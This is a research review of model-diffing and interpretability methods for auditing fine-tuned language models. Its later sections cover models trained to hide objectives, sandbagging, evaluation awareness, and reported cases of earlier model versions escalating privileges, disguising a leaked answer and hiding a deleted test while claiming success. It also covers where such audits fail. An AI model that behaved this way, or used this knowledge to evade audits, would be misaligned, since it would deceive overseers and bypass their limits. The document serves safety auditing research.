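To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Training can raise a token's logit without raising it enough for the model ever to write that token. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for these increases.

Their method takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web documents, which gives a set $C$ of 30,000 contexts. For each context $x$ and token $v$, it computes the change in the logit,

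$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell_T^v(x) - \ell_S^v(x)$$

where $\ell_T^v$ is the trained model's logit for the token and $\ell_S^v$ is the starting model's. It then counts how often each token is among the $K$ largest rises, with $K$ usually set to 100:

$$s(v) = \sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[\,v \in \text{top-}K \text{ of } \Delta(x)\,\right]$$

The tokens with the highest counts are the output. Here is a small example with three contexts, four tokens and $K = 2$:

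| Context | cake | oven | river | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train was" | **+2.0** | **+1.1** | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| "In 1987 the" | **+1.6** | +0.2 | **+1.9** | 0.0 |
| "She opened her" | **+2.4** | **+1.5** | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| **Count** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

"Cake" ranks first, even though the trained model might never write it after any of these phrases. "River" rose a lot in one context, perhaps by chance, but it ranks low because the ranking counts how many contexts a word rose in. In a real model with false beliefs about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant word, rose in 20,179, by 0.67 on average. Kocher and colleagues report that simply averaging the changes tended to give noisy results or none.

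The method needs no activations, but the two models must share a vocabulary. Log probabilities work just as well as logits, because converting one to the other shifts every token's score in a context by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

A variant groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. It produced one group for each subject when applied to a model with false beliefs about baking and code comments. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

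#### Diff Mining against ADL

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the false baking facts. They trained several versions, from one that saw only the invented documents to one that saw twice as much ordinary pretraining text as invented text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and an AI agent given its token list identified the training topic better. They plot the margin and call it significant, but don't give a number.

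The comparison covers one model and one topic. It also uses ADL with the logit lens, but Patchscope gave better results in the original ADL study, so the lead over the best version of ADL may be smaller.

A harder test was an auditing game with Llama 3.3 70B, which had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and had then been trained to hide them. One claimed bias was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish. Diff Mining's list included tokens related to more than a third of the 52 claims. "AI" was among the largest rises in 60.6% of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language involved in another bias) in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. Different reference texts revealed different biases. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a bias about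 answers in Spanish, and a set of mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched one about how to write probabilities.

"More than a third" is a generous count. The researchers matched tokens to biases while looking at the list of biases, and some matches are loose, such as "math" for the claim that reward models favor answers that reassure users that math can be hard. An auditor who saw "math" or "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate but not what the bias was. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 52 an unrelated list of tokens would match. Still, a quick pass over web text gave an auditor several good leads on a large model with many separate quirks and training meant to hide them.

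Some leads will be false. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic tokens often rose too. They suspect the web text partly undid earlier training that had suppressed such words. An auditor could easily mistake the rise for a sign of a hidden behaviour.

### Exaggerating the difference while the model writes

Contrastive decoding uses the same predictions to produce text. At each step, it chooses the next token $v$ from the distribution

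$$p(v) \propto \frac{p_T(v)^{1+\beta}}{p_S(v)^{\beta}}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the trained and starting models' probabilities. With $\beta = 0$, this is just the trained model. Larger values favour whatever training made more likely. Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 20%, while "cake" has 0.3% in the starting model and 3% in the trained one. With $\beta = 1$, "the" gets a weight of 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2 and "cake" gets 0.03²/0.003 = 0.3. "Cake" was much less likely than "the" and is now the likelier of the two.

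Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* used this kind of amplification to bring out rare harmful behaviours. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues later used it in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) to recover what a model learned. They left out the chat format and started the text with either nothing or a single word such as "The" or "In". Without a given topic, the model could produce whatever training reinforced. A language model then summarised 50 of the resulting texts.

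The test of contrastive decoding used five sets of false facts, each taught to four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A grade of 4 out of 5 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the training documents. Contrastive decoding averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 pairs of fact set and model, while ADL averaged 2.42 over all 20. Contrastive decoding took 17 seconds per pair on one GPU, compared with 2,906 seconds (about 48 minutes) for ADL.

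Comparing the trained model with the starting model wasn't always necessary. With $\beta = 0$, which leaves out the starting model, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model still averaged 3.71, so the text it generated freely revealed most of what it had learned. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged only 1.82 without amplification, but 4.36 with the best settings the researchers found.

The texts also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a cake researcher in one model's texts and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another's. The language model that wrote the training documents had made her up and reused her across unrelated subjects, though she was not one of the planted facts. In four of the five sets, she appears in between a quarter and just over half of the documents. An auditor can therefore recover accidental features of the training data as well as what the data was meant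 to teach.

Contrastive decoding can miss changes that Diff Mining catches. To keep the text coherent, Brzozowski and colleagues exclude any token less than a tenth as probable as the trained model's most likely token. In the example above, "cake" would be excluded if the trained model gave it a probability of 1% instead of 3%, but Diff Mining would still count the increase from training.

### Comparing only the answers

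An outside auditor may have only the text that two models produce. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

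The researchers compared this plain language-model method with one that passes the same answers through a separate reader model and uses an SAE to find features that fire more often on one model's text. The two did about equally well at predicting which model would show a behaviour and at finding interesting behaviours, but the language-model method gave more useful descriptions. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its description was that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The SAE method doesn't use the internals of the models being compared, so this result isn't evidence about crosscoders or difference SAEs.

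Both methods also identified a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. Detecting a rarer behaviour would require far more prompts, or better chosen ones.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. They detected a real side effect of the training, shorter and poorer answers, but not the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never put the assumption into words on these prompts, so comparing its answers couldn't expose it. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

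### Why narrow model organisms flatter every method

Most of these results come from models trained on a single subject, which makes the effects of training easier to detect. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favoring baking in every context. The training doesn't teach it when baking is relevant, because baking is relevant in every document. The resulting bias appears on the first few words of any web page, which is where ADL measures it.

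*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this explanation by undoing the shift. In three trained models, the researchers restored the starting model's values, but only along the direction of the average difference. All three became worse at predicting their training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because replacing almost any direction disrupted it.

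If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary pretraining text for every ten of the 40,000 invented documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the AI agents' average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Part of the effect may come from weaker learning, since a small Llama model lost its trace at the one-to-ten ratio but also learned the false facts less well. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the added text interfered less with learning the false facts but still weakened the trace.

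Ordinary chat training, which covers a huge range of subjects, left little or no trace that ADL could read. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject left a stronger trace, as the study found when it compared some organisms with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model they were built from. That difference included all of chat training as well as the false facts, yet the agents identified the false facts about as well as they had in the comparison with the chat model.

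This affects the other methods too, because contrastive decoding's 16 out of 20 and Delta-Crosscoder's ten out of ten both come from narrowly fine-tuned models, many of them the same ones. In the SmolLM2 study, 40% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. High scores on such models show that a method can detect a strong signal. The ranking of methods may also be wrong, since a method that looks for a constant shift will do best where training leaves one.

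The evidence for Diff Mining is somewhat better, because it continued to outperform ADL as the data became more mixed and found leads in the model with 52 biases. Its results on broader training are more modest. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, its top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These tokens correctly identify a change of style, but they give little information about what the model now does differently.

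### What a crosscoder adds, and what it costs

The simpler methods mostly identify a subject or a style. A crosscoder also shows which tokens a feature is active on and whether one or both models have it. This matters most for changes that depend on context. If a backdoor shifts the activations by a length of 20 on one text in a thousand, it adds only 0.02 to ADL's average. A dictionary can have a separate latent for it, provided the trigger is in the text. Minder and colleagues, for example, found separate latents for several reasons to refuse a request, whereas a list of favoured tokens would more likely show a few words of apology.

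A difference SAE offers much of this, but it can't tell a created feature from a suppressed one. It also works only when one model's activations can be subtracted from the other's, such as when one model is a trained version of the other. A crosscoder can compare models from different developers. Among the simpler methods, only comparing the models' answers can do this without adaptation.

Crosscoders take a lot of storage and work. Even for a model as small as Gemma 2 2B, storing 100 million pairs of activations at two bytes per number would take almost a terabyte. In Brzozowski and colleagues' tests, ADL stored less than 500 megabytes per comparison, and contrastive decoding stored less than a fifth of a megabyte. Diff Mining needs predictions for only 30,000 contexts. After training a crosscoder, the analyst still has to label thousands of latents, filter out the false ones and check that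 the rest reappear when training is repeated with another seed.

The extra detail may not require a crosscoder. Minder and colleagues note that latent scaling, their test for whether a latent is really new, might identify the same concepts in other kinds of dictionary, but they leave testing this to future work.

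## What comparisons have shown about concealment

The changes that matter most to a safety auditor may be ones that training has taught the model to hide. Evidence about concealment varies in strength. It may show only a correlation, such as a latent that fires more on evasive answers than on candid ones. Showing that a latent helps cause concealment requires steering or ablation. A comparison can also lead an auditor to a hidden strategy that nobody suspected, which is what an audit of a new model needs. Very little of the evidence comes from crosscoders, and most comes from ordinary SAEs that researchers applied either to the trained model alone or to several checkpoints in turn.

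### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing reward models. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have and taught them to Claude through synthetic documents. They then trained it on conversations that exploited 47 of the biases. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the model also exploited the other five, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit those 47. Further training taught it to hide the goal when questioned.

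Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, though the exercise gave them reason to expect that it had one. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and failed despite extensive efforts. Two of the successful teams used SAEs and quickly found latents related to reward-model biases.

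The audit is good evidence that SAEs can help people find an objective they haven't been told about. The third successful team worked without SAEs, so the audit doesn't show that they were necessary. Relevant latents were also more likely to form because Anthropic had trained the SAE on this model's own activations and data, including the synthetic documents. The audit didn't test model diffing, since the reported findings concern only the trained model.

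Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it. In the final stage, adversarial training, an automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that hid its objective over those that admitted it. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew the objective.

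Two indirect methods also failed. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a third-person description of the assistant. On Anthropic's original model, the two methods had revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

The researchers then tried a public SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They examined the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of these, latent 30277, fired where the model exploited a bias, for instance on an unnecessary decimal point, a film recommendation or a reminder to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents. In the starting model, it had fired mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects, including machine learning.

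This latent looks repurposed, but the comparison isn't controlled. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the starting model's activations on ordinary conversations and the trained model's on bias-exploiting ones. They don't report running the starting model on the bias-exploiting answers, so the latent may have responded to them before training too. They also knew the objective when they picked this latent out of the 20, and they report no steering with it. They say they can't tell without a blind audit whether finding it would have helped anyone uncover the objective.

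### Latents that fire on concealing answers

An independent researcher used the same model and SAE to look for latents that distinguish concealing answers from confessions. The data were 3,573 pairs from the adversarial training stage, each with one answer of either kind to the same prompt. The researcher ran each answer through the model without its prompt, averaged the activations at layer 50, and encoded that average with the SAE. For latent $i$, the difference is

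$$D_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_i\!\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_n^{\text{conceal}}\right) - f_i\!\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_n^{\text{confess}}\right)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_n$ is the average activation over an answer. A positive value means that the latent is more active on concealing answers.

With 65,536 latents, some would differ by chance, so the researcher divided the usual 5% significance threshold by that number, which gives about 0.00000076. The write-up describes 43 latents that meet this threshold and are more active on concealment. The count is approximate because the published code includes differences in either direction, and one of the five example latents misses the threshold.

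The larger difficulty is that the model was reading these answers, not writing them. Concealing answers often open with praise ("That's an excellent question") or with stock phrases about being an AI language model. A latent for polite evasion would separate the two groups in almost any model, including one with nothing to hide. The researcher therefore ran the same answers through the starting model, and a second follow-up ran them through the checkpoints in between. The table shows $D_i$ for four latents:

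| Latent | Typical text | Starting model | After synthetic documents | After learning to exploit biases | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | Not labelled | About 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | Praise, then a vague answer | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | Stock phrases about being an AI | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | Not labelled | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

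Comparing the trained model with the starting model changes how we should read these latents. For latent 33404, the whole difference of 0.0168 arose in training. For 53054, about half of the final difference was there before training, so training amplified an existing response to this kind of text. The difference for 57634 was larger in the starting model than in the final one. An analyst with only the trained model might have reported all of them as signs of learned concealment.

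The second follow-up concludes that the two deflection latents, 53054 and 6725, emerge only with adversarial training. This fits 6725 better than 53054. Both latents have differences close to zero at the two intermediate checkpoints, but 53054 already had a difference of 0.0200 in the starting model, which is roughly three standard errors if the uncertainty was similar to the final model's. Adversarial training therefore seems to have restored and strengthened the response of 53054 rather than created it. Latent 33404 peaked after training on the synthetic documents, before the model had any training in hiding its objective, so a latent can be new in the trained model without being a product of concealment training.

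Neither follow-up steers or ablates a latent, so neither tests causation. The final model had also trained on these pairs, so some latents may reflect familiarity with the preferred answers. The second follow-up separately tested behaviour by telling the model that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature of an answer, such as bullet points. Across 2,250 answers, the model complied 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time, respectively. The model gave reward models no special treatment when the prompt stated their preferences openly, but this test doesn't show whether it treats them specially when it is hiding something.

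### A hidden word

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms. One was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned to give hints about a secret word, "gold", without saying it. Delta-Crosscoder, which pushes differences between two models into a reserved part of the dictionary, found two latents with distinct effects.

Strengthening one latent made the model more cautious and more likely to refuse. Strengthening the other made it answer unrelated questions, such as "What's on your mind?", with riddles and indirect hints. Steering in the opposite direction suppressed these effects. Neither latent made the model say the secret word, "gold", but the texts that activated the second latent most strongly mentioned gold alongside things like precious metals and wedding rings.

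Steering showed that the second latent can produce the guessing game, and reading its top texts showed what the game was about. Neither result isolates a mechanism for withholding the word. The cautious latent is a possible mechanism, but it may have little to do with the secret, because the organisms trained on bad advice also had a latent that controlled refusals.

Kassem and colleagues knew the word when they checked the latents. In their separate blind test, GPT-5.2 identified what this model had learned with a perfect score, but the researchers had chosen which latent it saw. The Activation Difference Lens also scored perfectly, and all three older crosscoders found a working latent for the model. The case was probably easy because the fine-tuning was narrow and centred on one explicit word.

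One model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) had learned the user's gender but refused to reveal it when asked. During the refusal, methods that read the model's activations picked up strong signals for "female". The auditor was a smaller language model, which received prior information about the secret to make a single guess feasible. The experiment shows that a model's internals can reveal an answer it withholds, provided the auditor knows roughly what to ask.

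### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. This can mislead an auditor much as intentional deception would, though it needn't be intentional. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a comparison that addressed this problem in a production model.

Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from partway through post-training and checked that it worked equally well on other snapshots. It then used this SAE to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of rationalism and AI safety were each among the ten with the largest increases on at least one test. On one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured only the prompts, so the increases couldn't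 come from the model's own remarks about being tested. There was little change on ordinary pretraining documents.

The analysts already had a suspicion when they started, because Anthropic had noticed that the model said more often that it was being tested as training progressed. The list of latents also needed interpretation. For the scenarios measured on prompts alone, only two of the top ten latents concerned artificial content, while others concerned word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons in data files. People had rewritten the automatic labels for all four latents that the card highlights.

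Anthropic then tested whether these representations affected behaviour by separately suppressing each of the four latents, six others related to fiction or simulation, and four directions from contrasting prompts such as "real" and "fictional" scenarios.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with one direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
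|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the synthetic temptations, suppressing ten random latents at the same strength reduced the model's remarks about testing less than targeted suppression did, and produced no misbehaviour. The effects of targeted suppression therefore weren't just damage that any steering would cause. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but suppressing a test-related direction led it to delete them. The model may have originally refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so, though Anthropic also considers it possible that steering degraded its reasoning.

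This is causal evidence about evaluation awareness, not about a plan to deceive. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, and can't rule out that some directions mix awareness of a test with a tendency to behave well.

The latents seem to have a smaller role in unsteered behaviour. Anthropic took 1,000 answers from the early snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the four latents' activations predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance. An auditor who saw the four latents increase could reasonably suspect that the tests overstated the model's safety, but couldn't tell from the increase alone by how much.

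### Cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model, which are closer to concealment in the ordinary sense. Anthropic hasn't observed such cover-ups in the final version.

In the first case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with greater privileges by injecting it into a configuration file, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. It wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation and concealed actions activated as the model wrote and ran these steps.

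In the second case, the model had instructions not to read the database records that held the answer to its task, but it accidentally retrieved the answer with a search that was too broad. No worrying latents fired during the search, which supports the view that this was a real mistake. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and privileged information became active. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source, and widened the stated uncertainty so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion fired as it did so.

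The latents fit these episodes well, but the evidence is correlational and comes from two selected transcripts. The model's text had also already revealed the concealment. In the first episode it called the plan "sneaky", and in the second it reasoned openly about how to make its estimate look plausible. The card reports no steering on either episode.

In a third episode, which left less evidence in the text, a user told the model not to change test files. The model broke a test in one, deleted the file, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic examined the activations with an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions included reasoning about a grader on about 10% of tokens, though the model's text never mentioned grading. The SAE had a latent that fired for knowing rule-breaking, but Anthropic found none for awareness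 of a grader. Anthropic trusts the descriptions here because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the relevant latent. However, the verbaliser can produce false details, and Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts of a grader affected the deletion. If the descriptions were right, a comparison of SAE latents would have missed the model's reasoning about a grader, which was the most important part of the episode.

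#### Why a change in activity is hard to interpret

Anthropic ran steering tests on related misconduct. In one transcript, the model had searched a running program's memory for credentials it didn't have. Strengthening a latent for unsafe and risky code made the model refuse the task more often, while suppressing it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Both changes reduced the search for credentials. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct, and only stronger steering led to refusals.

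Anthropic's explanation is that such a latent represents both the forbidden act and the sense that it is wrong. If so, an auditor who found that training had weakened a "concealment" latent couldn't tell from that alone whether the model had become less inclined to hide things or less likely to object to hiding them.

The card also examines how post-training changed behaviour. The researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted without authorisation more often than the pretrained model, but it engaged in deception and concealment modestly less often. The result is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers warn that the transcripts may already contain subtle misconduct that the pretrained model continues.

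Attempts to trace these changes to particular latents mostly failed. The effect of steering with a latent often changed during post-training, and there was no clear relation between a latent's effect on behaviour and how much its activity had risen or fallen. The lack of a clear relation is a serious difficulty for model diffing, since ranking latents by how much they changed assumes that larger changes are more likely to matter. Searching the training data for phrases that appeared in the misconduct sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples that had directly rewarded similar behaviour.

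### Finding a strategy without prior suspicion

In most of these cases, a person noticed a behaviour first and looked for its latents afterwards. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that researchers at Anthropic typically work in this order: they find worrying transcripts, identify the important latents in them, and may then use those latents to monitor other transcripts. Starting from the latents is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

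Der and colleagues tried to reduce the volume by averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training an SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary latents concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A judge using the latents to pick the right turn out of ten succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones.

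Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview during training came closer to open-ended discovery. Anthropic chose latents for general concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then flagged transcripts where they were unusually active. In one, the model searched for files containing its grading criteria. In another, it got around its assigned tools by opening an application that could run system commands. The analysts had specified the concepts in advance, but not these behaviors. The monitoring didn't compare checkpoints, and the conduct was visible in the transcripts once someone knew where to look. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems the latents revealed, but never used them as a direct training signal, so their readings were closer to a held-out test than the score of a probe the model was trained on.

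Blind audits better show what someone can find without knowing the answer, and their results are mixed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) asked a team to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The team didn't use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. When the researchers tried SAEs afterwards, two of the underperforming models had active latents for programming errors, hedging and refusal, and one also had latents for behaviours that its creators had added as distractions. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped the team.

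Automated auditors have also struggled with the original hidden-objective game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI investigator that could question the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It uncovered the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions.

An auditor may not need a model's internals if the model doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, who knew that some of the five might be saboteurs, classified them all correctly within two hours. An automated agent had generated the evidence, about 2,100 transcripts per audit. The agent's own summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured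 the clearest examples. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result doesn't show that an auditor would catch a model that conceals its behaviour.

Tools that help with fine-tuned model organisms may also help less elsewhere. In an evaluation by Anthropic, AI agents tried to predict facts about a model's behaviour from a transcript, with or without access to the model's activations. Anthropic chose three activation-reading tools because each had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. None of them made the agents' predictions better than those from the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of agent.

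## Designing an audit of a model trained on an internal signal

No published study appears to have used a crosscoder to compare a model before and after training on a probe's score. Prasad et al. and Wehner and Fritz trained models that would suit such a comparison, but checked those models with probes and outside graders. Anyone designing the audit therefore has to rely on related studies.

### The nearest published case

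Unlearning, which trains a model to lose some of its knowledge, comes closest. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters before and after RMU, a method for removing knowledge that could help someone build weapons. RMU's loss pushes the model's activations for hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps those for harmless text close to their old values. The training signal is therefore internal, though it doesn't come from a probe.

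The researchers trained BatchTopK crosscoders on 200 million tokens of general text, without the unlearning data. A language model described the latents that had changed, and they sorted the descriptions by subject. These subjects predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which parts of MMLU the unlearning had damaged, compared with 47% for random choices. Stronger unlearning also shifted the decoder lengths further, as we would expect if training suppressed features by degrees.

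Some of the study's other scores are harder to interpret. For a model trained to write insecure code, precision was 100% and accuracy equalled recall, at 68.2%, which happens when every item in the test is a true side effect. Such a test can't detect false alarms, and a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Kassem, Shi and colleagues also call their findings correlational, because attributing a side effect to one intervention would require a controlled experiment.

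### The starting model and the control run

The audit has to begin before training. The developer saves the starting model, the probe, the training data and the random seed, since an auditor may be unable to reconstruct them afterwards. The developer also trains a control model from the same starting model, on the same data and for the same number of steps, but without the internal signal.

Harmless training also changes a model's internals, sometimes a great deal. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked how far activations moved along seven directions for alignment-related traits, in 24 runs on four models. Activations moved far in some benign runs, but only runs on dangerous data exceeded the study's 6% threshold for misaligned answers. A classifier using the trait directions missed 1.8% of the risky checkpoints, while one using seven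 random directions missed 43.9%.

Ordinary training can change how well a probe works. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the AUC of a correctness probe rose from 0.912 to 0.982. When they added that probe to the reward, performance collapsed. An auditor with only the probe-rewarded model would not know that the probe tends to improve when the reward doesn't include it.

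The right control depends on the training method. For a probe penalty, it is the same run with the penalty's weight set to zero. A probe reward is harder to remove because it may be the only training signal. The control can instead shuffle the scores among the answers, which keeps the updates about as large while breaking their link to the activations. But a model trained on shuffled scores won't become more honest, and becoming more honest presumably changes activations by itself. A second control model could be trained toward the same behaviour using an outside grader that never reads activations. Prasad and colleagues used probes largely because such grading is expensive, so a developer might afford only a short run.

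### One crosscoder with three decoders

The auditor now has three models: the starting model ($S$), the control ($C$) and the trained model ($T$). Two separate crosscoders, one for $S$ and $C$ and one for $S$ and $T$, would each show changes, but their latents wouldn't correspond. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) solved this with a single crosscoder for three models: a starting model, a copy trained by reinforcement learning and a copy trained to imitate worked solutions. They trained both copies themselves, on identical data, so that differences between the copies would come from the training method.

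Applied to an audit, the encoder reads all three activations and each model has its own decoder:

$$f_i = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w}_i^S \cdot \mathbf{x}^S + \mathbf{w}_i^C \cdot \mathbf{x}^C + \mathbf{w}_i^T \cdot \mathbf{x}^T + b_i\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m = \mathbf{b}^m + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^m$$

Here $m$ stands for any of the three models and $\sigma$ is the rule that keeps only some latents active. Each model's share of a latent is

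$$a_i^m = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^m\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^C\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|}$$

The three shares add up to 1. (Shi and colleagues measure length by adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries.) The pattern of shares suggests which part of the training to credit:

| Starting model | Control | Trained model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | All three models have the feature |
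| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Ordinary training created it |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | It appears only with the signal |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | The signal suppressed it |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ordinary training suppressed it |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Ordinary training creates it, and the signal prevented that |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Ordinary training suppresses it, and the signal prevented that |

An auditor can't detect the last two patterns without a control. For repurposed features, the auditor uses cosines to compare each latent's direction across the models. If the direction in the control still matches the starting model's but the direction in the trained model doesn't, the signal is a plausible cause of the change.

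Adding a third model strengthens BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.4 in each model has a total benefit of 0.8 with two models and 1.2 with three, so it ranks above a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the trained model alone only when the third model is included. It therefore makes sense to train a second crosscoder on just the control and the trained model, or to reserve part of the dictionary for the differences between them.

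The L1 loss isn't a good solution. Shi and colleagues used an L1-type penalty and found many latents specific to the imitation-trained model but few specific to the one trained by reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK and found that a round of imitation created no features. The student in Yu and colleagues' study imitated a different kind of teacher, so the training data may explain the disagreement, but some of Shi and colleagues' new latents may also be artefacts of the loss.

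Decoder shares may fail to separate the models, as they did in Yu and colleagues' distillation runs, but their swap readout can be extended to three models. The auditor puts one model's activation into all three inputs, records which latents fire, and repeats this for the other two models. Yu and colleagues used this method on one of their teacher models. They also rescale each activation to a common average length, because the firing threshold is sensitive to scale.

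### The null comparison and the text

Some latents will differ between the control and the trained model by chance. To estimate how many false alarms to expect, the auditor trains a second control with a new seed, puts it in the trained model's place, and repeats the whole procedure, including the cut-offs. The number of latents flagged in this comparison is the estimate. Comparing two identical copies of a model, as in the Delta-Crosscoder study, is too easy a test. An auditor who updates an old dictionary instead of training a new one also needs the null-step control.

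The text should include prompts that brought out the behaviour in the starting model, along with ordinary text for comparison. Each model writes its own answers, and the auditor runs every answer through all three models so that the inputs match. Holding back half of the prompts for a second test also helps, because a latent that stands out among tens of thousands on the first half may do so by chance.

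### From a ranked list to a cause

Anthropic warns that one comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. The size of a latent's change is a weak guide, so the auditor can instead look at prompts where the models behave differently. Shi and colleagues did this for reasoning skills. They took questions that the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly and the starting model didn't, and ranked latents by the difference in their average activation. They kept the latents that scored highly on all five tasks, which left 50 in one model and 16 in another. In an audit, the equivalent would be prompts on which the control deceives and the trained model apparently doesn't.

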